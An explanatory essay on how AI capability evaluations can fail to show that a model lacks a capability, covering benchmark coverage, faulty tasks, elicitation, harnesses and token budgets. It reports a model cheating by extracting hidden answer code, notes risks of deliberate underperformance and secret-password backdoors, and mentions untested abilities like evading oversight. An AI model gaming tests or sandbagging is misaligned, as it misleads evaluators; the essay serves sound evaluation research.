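Some researchers publish tables showing which tests cover which capabilities. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that clean up after a computer intrusion, has a table with a row for each capability and a column for each of ten simulated intrusions. Each cell lists the checkpoints that test that capability in that intrusion. Only two of the ten intrusions have checkpoints for Windows malware files. A blank cell isn't necessarily a gap in coverage, because an intrusion on a Linux machine may involve no Windows malware. But if a model failed the Windows malware checkpoints, the evidence would come from only two scenarios.

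A field's benchmarks can also all miss the same capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 benchmarks and finds that most categories of risk have at least one. But none of the 40 tests whether an agent keeps its safety instructions when software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory. Good results on all 40 would therefore not show whether an agent keeps those instructions, even though every agent that runs for long enough has its conversation condensed.

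*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) matched 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess. Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. Offensive cyber capabilities had 31 questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities had 17.

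Other tests may still cover these capabilities. The six benchmarks exclude coding and mathematics tests, as well as the specialised SecureBio tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The small counts are also rough, because a language model matched questions to capabilities. In a check against human experts on 597 questions, it found 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. Even so, the map shows that a developer could not use a low score on these six benchmarks to argue that its model cannot automate AI research.

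### Matching a test to the right part

A benchmark's label is a poor guide to the capability it tests. The map by Prandi and colleagues matches benchmark questions to capabilities, and 9,502 questions, about 81% of all the matches, fall under processing several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. But most of these are text questions that only refer to something visual, such as a geometry problem with the diagram described in words. A model that cannot process images could pass them, and a model that failed them might just be bad at geometry. Very few of the questions can therefore support a claim that a model cannot process images.

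*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for this problem. It examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what a benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for it. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available. Such questions can differ from the rest of the task family in ways nobody intended. For instance, examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on their exam are a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

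Failures can be hard to interpret because most tasks need several abilities at once. Of the benchmarks in the review, 61.2% measured something with several components, and 21.1% required answers in a structured format that can itself be difficult for a model. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, needs reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic. A model that fails a GSM8K problem lacked at least one of these abilities on that occasion, but the score alone cannot show which. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the side skills separately and allowing retries for formatting errors. Evaluators who do this can classify a failure by its cause.

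The review's percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

### From tested parts to untested ones

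Filling every row takes a lot of testing, so evaluators want to use results from one part of a family as evidence about another. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out mathematically when this is possible, and the answer is very different for claims about averages than for claims about rules.

Suppose evaluators want to know a model's error rate in each of m environments, for example ten hospitals, to within a margin ε. If the hospitals have nothing in common, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to m/ε². To prove this, Wu and colleagues imagine a model whose error rate in each environment is set slightly above or slightly below one half by a separate coin toss. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Evaluators learn nothing about one environment from the others, so they need that many samples in each. With a margin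 of 5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, so evaluators would need on the order of 4,000 samples for ten unrelated hospitals, though the theorem doesn't determine the exact number.

Overlap between environments reduces the number. Evaluators can draw all their cases from a single pool and then, for each hospital, give extra weight to the kinds of case that are common there. This works as long as no hospital sees many cases that are rare in the pool. Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch by a quantity V, the χ²-radius. For any pool, they find the environment whose mix of cases differs most from it, and V is that difference for the best possible pool. The number of samples that suffices is then proportional to

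(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the chance of error that the evaluators will accept. For ten hospitals with no cases in common, 1 + V works out at 10, so pooling gains nothing. If half of each hospital's cases follow a mix common to all ten and half are unique to it, 1 + V drops to about 4.3. If nine-tenths follow the common mix, it is about 1.5, and testing all ten hospitals costs little more than testing one.

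An estimate that is accurate to within ε can show that a success rate is low as well as that it is high, so this theorem should also apply to absence claims stated as a rate. It assumes that evaluators know each environment's mix of cases, which they usually don't for a part of the family that nobody has examined. Overlap here also means that environments share cases, which is stricter than having similar ones. A doctor who expects a model to do as badly on poisonings as on infections is therefore relying on a belief about models, not on the theorem.

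Claims about rules are much harder to test. The claim that a model can add means that it gets every sum right, so one wrong answer counts against it. There are about 1.1 trillion sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. Suppose that a model errs only on 1,001 consecutive entries in a list of these sums, and evaluators don't know where they are. If the evaluators asked 274 million questions, they would have at most a 25% chance of finding an error, and would otherwise see a perfect record. Wu and colleagues use this idea to prove that black-box tests, in which evaluators see only the answers, cannot in general certify such a capability with any practical number of questions. Their proof covers Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and they expect something similar to hold for neural networks.

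The theorem is about certifying that a model is correct. Wu and colleagues do not apply it to absence, although the logic looks the same with successes and failures exchanged. The hidden run would then be 1,001 tasks that a model can do among a trillion that it can't, and no practical number of failures would show that it never succeeds. Most claims of absence avoid this problem because they state a success rate, and success on a billionth of the tasks is far below any sensible threshold. The problem remains for a claim that no input will bring out some behaviour, because someone may have trained the model to respond to a secret password that ordinary tests would almost certainly never include.

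Results on tested inputs can be informative about untested ones when the evaluator knows what kind of function is under test. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random questions would expose a wrong one about 99.9% of the time. Nobody has shown that a language model's successes and failures are distributed in a way that makes a small random sample this informative.

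### Failing at an easier component

Evaluators often have results only for a component of the capability they care about. Failing that component is strong evidence that a model lacks the whole capability only if the whole task requires the component and the model was tested with the same tools it would have for that task.

A failed component test can be much weaker evidence that a model lacks the whole capability if some models manage without the component. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models with the component pass the test, as do 2% of those without it, and that half of the models lacking the whole capability have the component. If the component is necessary, failing the test lowers the probability that a model has the whole capability from 50% to about 9%. If 40% of the models with the whole capability manage without the component, the same failure lowers the probability only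 to about 45%. Even when the component is necessary, passing the test raises the probability only to about 66%, because many models have the component but not the whole capability. Unlike most tests, a test of a necessary component therefore gives stronger evidence of absence than of presence.

Arithmetic is a component of GSM8K that a model can avoid doing itself. Bean and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators gave their model a calculator. A model that cannot multiply long numbers by itself may still solve word problems with that tool. If the claim being tested allows calculators, failure at multiplication is therefore little evidence that the model can't solve the problems.

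Other ways to pass a test can be harder to foresee. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, with hidden tests that check the model's change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 added it, and its written reasoning showed that it had information from the software's release notes, presumably from its training data. This pass is no evidence of programming skill, but it shows that a model could pass without guessing the parameter's name, a possibility that a careful evaluator could have missed.

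The safety-case template from Goemans and colleagues relies on a related inference, from failure at easy cyberattacks to failure at harder ones. This assumes that models and people find roughly the same tasks easy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how long a task models can complete, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so the consistent failures were probably not bad luck. An evaluator who happened to choose only tasks that GPT-5 always failed would have badly underestimated its performance on other tasks of the same length.

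### When testing thins out above a threshold

Evaluators may test the lower levels of a dangerous capability thoroughly and the higher levels hardly at all, because hard tests cost more to build. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how this affects the chance of noticing that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold. The paper places all levels of danger on a single scale and gives each level a detection rate, r, which is higher where testing is better.

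Imagine cutting the stretch of the scale between the threshold and the model's true level into many thin slices. In a slice of width d, the tests reveal the model's ability with a probability of about r × d. Evaluators miss the crossing only if they detect nothing in any slice. Multiplying the chances of detecting nothing gives, for a constant rate,

chance of a miss = exp(−r × distance above the threshold)

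At a detection rate of 1, a model 2 units above the threshold has an exp(−2) chance, or about 14%, of going unnoticed. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is exp(−0.2), or about 82%. The table gives the chances for other distances.

| Distance above the threshold | Rate 1 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 2 units | 14% | 37% | 82% |
| 5 units | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

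In the rule for a failed test, the chance of a miss is 1 − s, where s is the sensitivity. The calculation assumes no false passes (f = 0), so the chance of a miss is also the likelihood ratio. Finding nothing would lower a 50% probability that a model is 2 units over the threshold to about 12% at the higher rate and 45% at the lower one. The top row of the table shows that even good tests can easily miss a model slightly over the threshold. Finding no crossing is therefore much stronger evidence against a large crossing than against a small one.

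In an example from Bova and colleagues, the threshold is at level 5 and the most dangerous model is at level 10. With even testing across all levels, evaluators have a little under a 10% chance of missing the crossing. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 40%, even though nothing has changed near the threshold. If evaluators also set the threshold above level 6, the chance exceeds 80%. If they test only above the threshold, they may eventually detect the crossing, but they will have had little warning that it was close.

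These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real detection rates are hard to estimate. Their single scale is also a strong assumption, given GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length. They estimate a lower bound on how dangerous a system is, and leave for future work the corresponding estimate of what it cannot do. The formula is still useful for comparing plans, because it shows that evaluators who can add only a few tests should not put them all where testing is already dense.

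### A suite that runs out of hard tasks

The suite behind METR's tracker is an example of a test suite with few tasks at the hardest level. METR records how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

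The 16 hours is closer to the limit of the test suite than to the limit of the model, so it gives almost no support to a claim that the model can't do week-long tasks. According to the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's own documentation reports that Mythos Preview completed two out of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Those two successes are enough to refute the claim that the model can't do any task of that length, though three tasks are far too few to estimate a success rate.

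Most of the suite's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The tasks are also tidier than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. A long horizon could therefore overstate what a model would do in an office, even though the suite may have too few long tasks to show everything the model can do in software.

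METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models whose time horizons METR had not measured. METR gives limited capacity as the reason and warns against treating the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

Even a well-covered row is weak evidence if the tasks in it are faulty. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

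They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description never gave. One problem asked for support for Python type hints, but its tests required a function named "get_annotation", which made many correct solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The original change behind one of these problems had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one, and models that fixed it correctly still failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

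These are spurious failures, caused by an easily fixed obstacle rather than a lack of ability. If a capable programmer always failed the faulty problems and always passed the sound ones, the sensitivity of a problem drawn at random from the 138 would be only about 0.41. With a false-pass rate of 0.02, a failure would lower the probability that a model has the capability from 50% to only 38%. The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is lower. But 82 faulty problems out of 500 would still limit an otherwise perfect programmer to 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Most of the best-scoring model's failures could therefore have been caused by faulty problems.

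OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

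OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits when people blame failures on the test. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports independently auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is similar to OpenAI's figures but somewhat lower. Much of the difference seems to come from OpenAI also counting tasks whose tests are too lax, so that an incomplete fix can pass. Without those, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25% of the benchmark, close to the top of the independent range.

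Lax tests cause false passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score about 70%. But the best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests are one likely reason. Another is that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding such copying. Both faults bring s and f closer together, which makes a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

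### Scores that depend on what counts as cheating

When a model gets the right result by a forbidden method, evaluators have to decide what to record. METR (2026) found that this decision could outweigh every other factor in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

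| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. How to score cheating attempts depends on the claim. Counting them as failures makes sense if the claim is that the model will do honest work when asked. It is a poor basis for saying that the model can't do the work, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. For that claim, the cheating attempts are missing data, and discarding them is fairer. But discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so those rows of a coverage map are empty again and the interval is very wide.

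Counting the attempts as successes makes sense if the claim is that the model cannot get the result by any means. Even then, the system that an attacker wants to break into may not have a bug like the one in the test environment, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the suite is reliable.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a reasonable use of background evidence, and the conclusion may well be right. But OpenAI supplied the scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions. A reader who distrusts the scores would have to rely mainly on the trend, which cannot rule out that one model is well ahead of it.

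## Checking that the model had a fair chance to succeed

Even when a test covers the right tasks and scores them correctly, capable models may fail it because the evaluators gave them no room to reason, no tools or too little time. The test then has low sensitivity, so a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. A 2024 cybersecurity benchmark shows how much such conditions can lower a score.

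### A test that left no room for reasoning

CyberSecEval 2, which Meta released in 2024, included tests of whether language models could exploit memory flaws in small programs. Each test gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would crash the program or make it print a score that normal use could not produce. The model had to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, without writing out any reasoning. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber exploitation in their present state.

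Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought these rules made the tests unrealistically difficult because the model could not form a hypothesis, test it and try again, as people do when they look for vulnerabilities. They built Naptime, a scaffold that gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of its answers, with up to 16 steps per attempt. The table shows their results on the buffer-overflow tests, where 1.00 means the model solved every task.

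| Model | Original rules, 1 attempt | Original rules, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta's paper scored GPT-4 Turbo at 0.05. Twenty attempts under the original rules raised the score to 0.20, but only through partial solutions, which a model could get by producing an input of about the right length. With tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. It could therefore solve every task with tools, but had fully solved none in 20 attempts without them. The original test's sensitivity to a full solution was close to zero, so failing it was almost no evidence about what the model could do with a debugger.

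The wording of the task also held some models back. Neither the original prompt nor Naptime's first version told the model that it had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and use it to reach a score of 1.0, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72, with tools and 20 attempts in both cases. They expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo as well, although tools hardly had, so its score of 0.21 was probably too low.

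A second group of tests, on advanced memory corruption, shows that better elicitation can also inflate a score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts, but many of the programs contained an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, the score fell to 0.55. Tools did not always help. On the corrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 on a single attempt without tools and 0.22 with them, so an evaluator who gave it only one attempt, with tools, would have underestimated it.

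Glazunov and Brand thought the models still needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful effect on their team's daily work. Each of these challenges has a bug that the model reaches by typing an input, whereas much of a researcher's work is finding the right place to look in a large system. Meta's conclusion about disruption may therefore have been right in 2024, but its test was not good evidence for it.

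The software developer Simon Willison reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the two benchmarks, only ExploitGym still has tasks that Astra fails, and the score alone is not enough to tell how many of those failures come from limits in the model and how many from the conditions of the test.

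### METR's elicitation guidelines

In 2024 METR published example guidelines for getting a fair score out of a model. The aim is to measure what the model could do with moderate further work, without requiring evaluators to do all of it. METR gives three reasons for not testing a model as it comes: someone might steal the weights and train the model further, users of a popular product will try far more prompts than any evaluator, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test.

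The evaluators start with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, if it doesn't already do so reliably, and give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and keep track of a task too long for its memory. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluators use whichever performs best. If a new model follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors, that is a sign that this step is unfinished.

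They then practise on a development set, a separate group of tasks they can experiment on freely. They look at why the model fails, improve the prompts, tools or training, and run the tasks again. They run the test set, which gives the reported score, only after this work is done. Keeping the two sets separate guards against tuning a scaffold so closely to particular tasks that its score is a poor guide to performance on others.

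Throughout, they sort failures into three types.

| Type of failure | How to recognise it | Example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the end of the instructions | Mend it |
| Real | No obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
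| Trade-off | An easy fix here might do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Mend it, or leave it after working on the commonest kinds in the development set |

METR suggests some ways to tell a spurious failure from a real one. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the model should keep erring in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how hard a task is, one line of advice in its prompt would probably fix the problem. If it sometimes overestimates the difficulty too, it may be bad at judging difficulty, which is a real limitation. Refusals usually count as spurious because a little further training tends to remove them.

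The evaluators can deal with a spurious failure by fixing its cause and rerunning the task, by correcting the mistake and letting the model continue, or by counting the run as a success. The last option makes sense when the claim is that the model lacks a capability, even though it sounds far too generous. To see why, suppose that an obstacle spoils 40% of runs whether or not the model is capable, and that in the other runs 90% of capable models and 2% of incapable ones pass. The table shows how one run changes the probability that the model has the capability, starting from 50%.

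| Treatment of spoiled runs | After a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 32% | 98% |
| Fix the obstacle and rerun | 9% | 98% |
| Count them as successes | 9% | 70% |

If an evaluator counts runs spoiled by an obstacle as successes, the only failures left are runs that the obstacle did not affect. A failure is then as informative as it would be if the obstacle had been fixed, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability. An evaluator who is short of time and wants to rule out a capability can accept that.

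METR asks evaluators to read every test run in which the model scored below the maximum and record why. An outside reviewer can then check that each remaining failure was real, a trade-off, or of a kind that the evaluators either had not seen on the development set or had tried to fix there. METR also asks evaluators to report red flags. If a model fails many easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If its scores on repeated runs of one task swing between 0 and 9 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. A much better score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting. A total that falls when evaluators exclude "spurious" runs suggests that somebody is gaming the evaluation.

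Evaluators should first try the procedure on a model whose abilities they already know. At the end, they state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the tested model's performance.

METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation with this method or shown by experiment that the three types of failure behave as the guidelines expect. The boundary between spurious and real failures is the weakest part of the guidelines, because it depends on predicting which failures would be easy to fix. Naptime's extra sentence clearly fits the definition of a spurious failure. The debugger is harder to classify, because building a good scaffold around it took a security team's expertise.

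### What evaluators do in practice

In June 2025, METR put less work into elicitation than the guidelines recommend when it evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models. It spent roughly one workday on eliciting each model, less than on some earlier ones, and used a slightly modified version of its own scaffold. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks. METR acknowledged that other scaffolds might have elicited much better performance, and that its set-up was not robust to a model underperforming on purpose. It also plotted each model's time horizon against the number of tokens used, and expected that a larger token budget would not substantially help any model except Qwen2.5-72B, which it could not run for longer because access was unreliable.

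The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, describes its checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and then test whether changing the prompt or scaffold makes a difference. They look for glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They also report changes that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The baseline helps in judging whether a capability is absent because it shows how much elicitation improved the score. If a week of work raised the score from 10% to 40%, a second week might well raise it further.

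AISI also adapts its elicitation effort to the kind of attacker the test is meant to represent. Attackers differ in how well they can write prompts, judge the answers and pay for computing, so the same model can fail for an amateur and succeed for an expert team. AISI treats the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which is probably realistic, since a researcher who follows a checklist and gives the model a debugger still has to work out how to design a good one.

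### Reading the failed runs

Scores alone seldom show whether a model had a fair chance, so evaluators also have to look at what it did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of scores that were too low for reasons found only in the logs, the step-by-step records of each run. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's suites, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict limits on acceptable answers in another benchmark led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

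Their most detailed case is τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can handle customer-service conversations while following an airline's policies. They first searched the results of 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse. Language models then read the logs and judged whether each answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had received. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

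Removing those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent got right on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents therefore averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty half of the benchmark, which could reveal almost nothing about their abilities. But the search started from tasks that agents failed, so it was less likely to find tasks whose faults made them too easy to pass.

To compare models fairly, evaluators need to review each model's failures equally closely. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, used automatic rules to mark mathematics answers from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. With the same limit on output length, DeepSeek scored 7.9 percentage points below Qwen. A panel of three language models then reviewed some of the answers that the rules had not marked correct. When the panel's unanimous verdicts replaced the original marks,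 DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But the panel had reviewed 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen, so the reversal may be due as much to this unequal review as to a difference in mathematical ability.

Reading logs takes time, and using language models to read them introduces errors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular mistake in a record is much easier than avoiding it over thousands of steps, and they recommend checking the automatic labels against human ones. Some evaluators also intervene during the run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes experiments in which people may help an agent past an obstacle unrelated to the capability being tested. In one of these, Claude agents built a C compiler. Such help prevents some spurious failures, but evaluators then have to report every intervention so that readers can judge whether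 the helper did part of the task.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that runs a test and connects the model to it. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

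The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so higher spending does not explain the better result. Whether the model could keep its earlier reasoning affected its score more than its reasoning effort setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, about 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

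OpenAI had noticed the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled Sol's scores. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that the models available in July couldn't play that game. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's two figures for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

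Ranking models is fairer when they all run in the same harness, and The Next Web criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the Standard harness. A claim that a model lacks a capability should instead be tested in the best harness the claim allows. If users can switch on retained reasoning, a claim about what they could achieve with the model has to allow it too, and the 62.7% then partly reflects the harness.

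### How many tokens are enough

Every test also has a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. Most scoring systems count running out as a failure, even though the model might have succeeded with a higher limit. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which models design electronic circuit layouts, GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. GLM-5.3 Flash might not have finished even with more time, but a report should separate those 51 attempts from the ones in which it submitted a poor design.

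Limits on the length of a single answer cause similar problems on much smaller tasks. Yang and Hou capped each answer at 2,048 tokens and found that 49 of 450 Qwen mathematics outputs, and 5 of 300 from DeepSeek, stopped before giving a final answer. When they raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, none did. Automatic marking then scored three of the five answers that had been cut short as correct and two as wrong. An unfinished answer should therefore count as missing data rather than as a success or a failure.

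In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change when models can use many more tokens. In their main experiment, six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each condition. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They also replaced old parts of the conversation with summaries and let the models submit up to 999 answers. In addition to this experiment, they used earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests.

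AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that scores kept rising well past the usual token budgets on FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics, though the study used only 12 problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, which the paper attributes to weak feedback. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A failure on a small budget is therefore a much better reason to doubt a model's medical advice than its ability to write software.

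How much feedback a model should fairly get also depends on the task. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right and let them try again until they succeeded. In the other, they told the models only that the answer had been saved. Immediate feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked. A doctor usually can't find out right away whether a diagnosis is correct, so telling the model about each wrong guess would overstate how well it could help her.

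The token budget matters most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task would take a skilled person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. It has seen this trend only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and with considerable variation. Its test The Last Ones is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. At 10 million, the test's sensitivity was close to zero, so a failure would have been almost no evidence that the model lacked the capability.

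These effects can change whether a model is judged dangerous. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the strongest models' time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured at an 80% chance of success rather than 50%. The larger budget also makes the trend in horizons about 60% steeper among models released over the past year, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A test with a fixed small budget therefore tends to become less sensitive as models improve, even if the tasks stay the same.

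A single run with a large token budget can be inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At that average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which a government institute or a frontier developer could afford but many academic groups could not. A group that can't afford this can still state the limit it used and restrict its claim to that limit.

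### When to stop

Somebody could always try another prompt, so evaluators should decide beforehand when to stop. Under METR's guidelines, they may stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures on the development set and dealt with every other major type. They may also stop after addressing the five most important causes of failure, if new causes keep appearing. This second condition saves a lot of work, but it applies exactly when further effort still seems to be helping, so an evaluator who stops there has more reason to expect that others will beat the score.

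Plotting success against budget is a more direct check. If success is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. A flat curve is some evidence that the budget was large enough, but only for that way of running the test. On the corrected memory-corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score without Naptime was 0.32 after both ten and 20 attempts, but it reached 0.55 with Naptime's tools.

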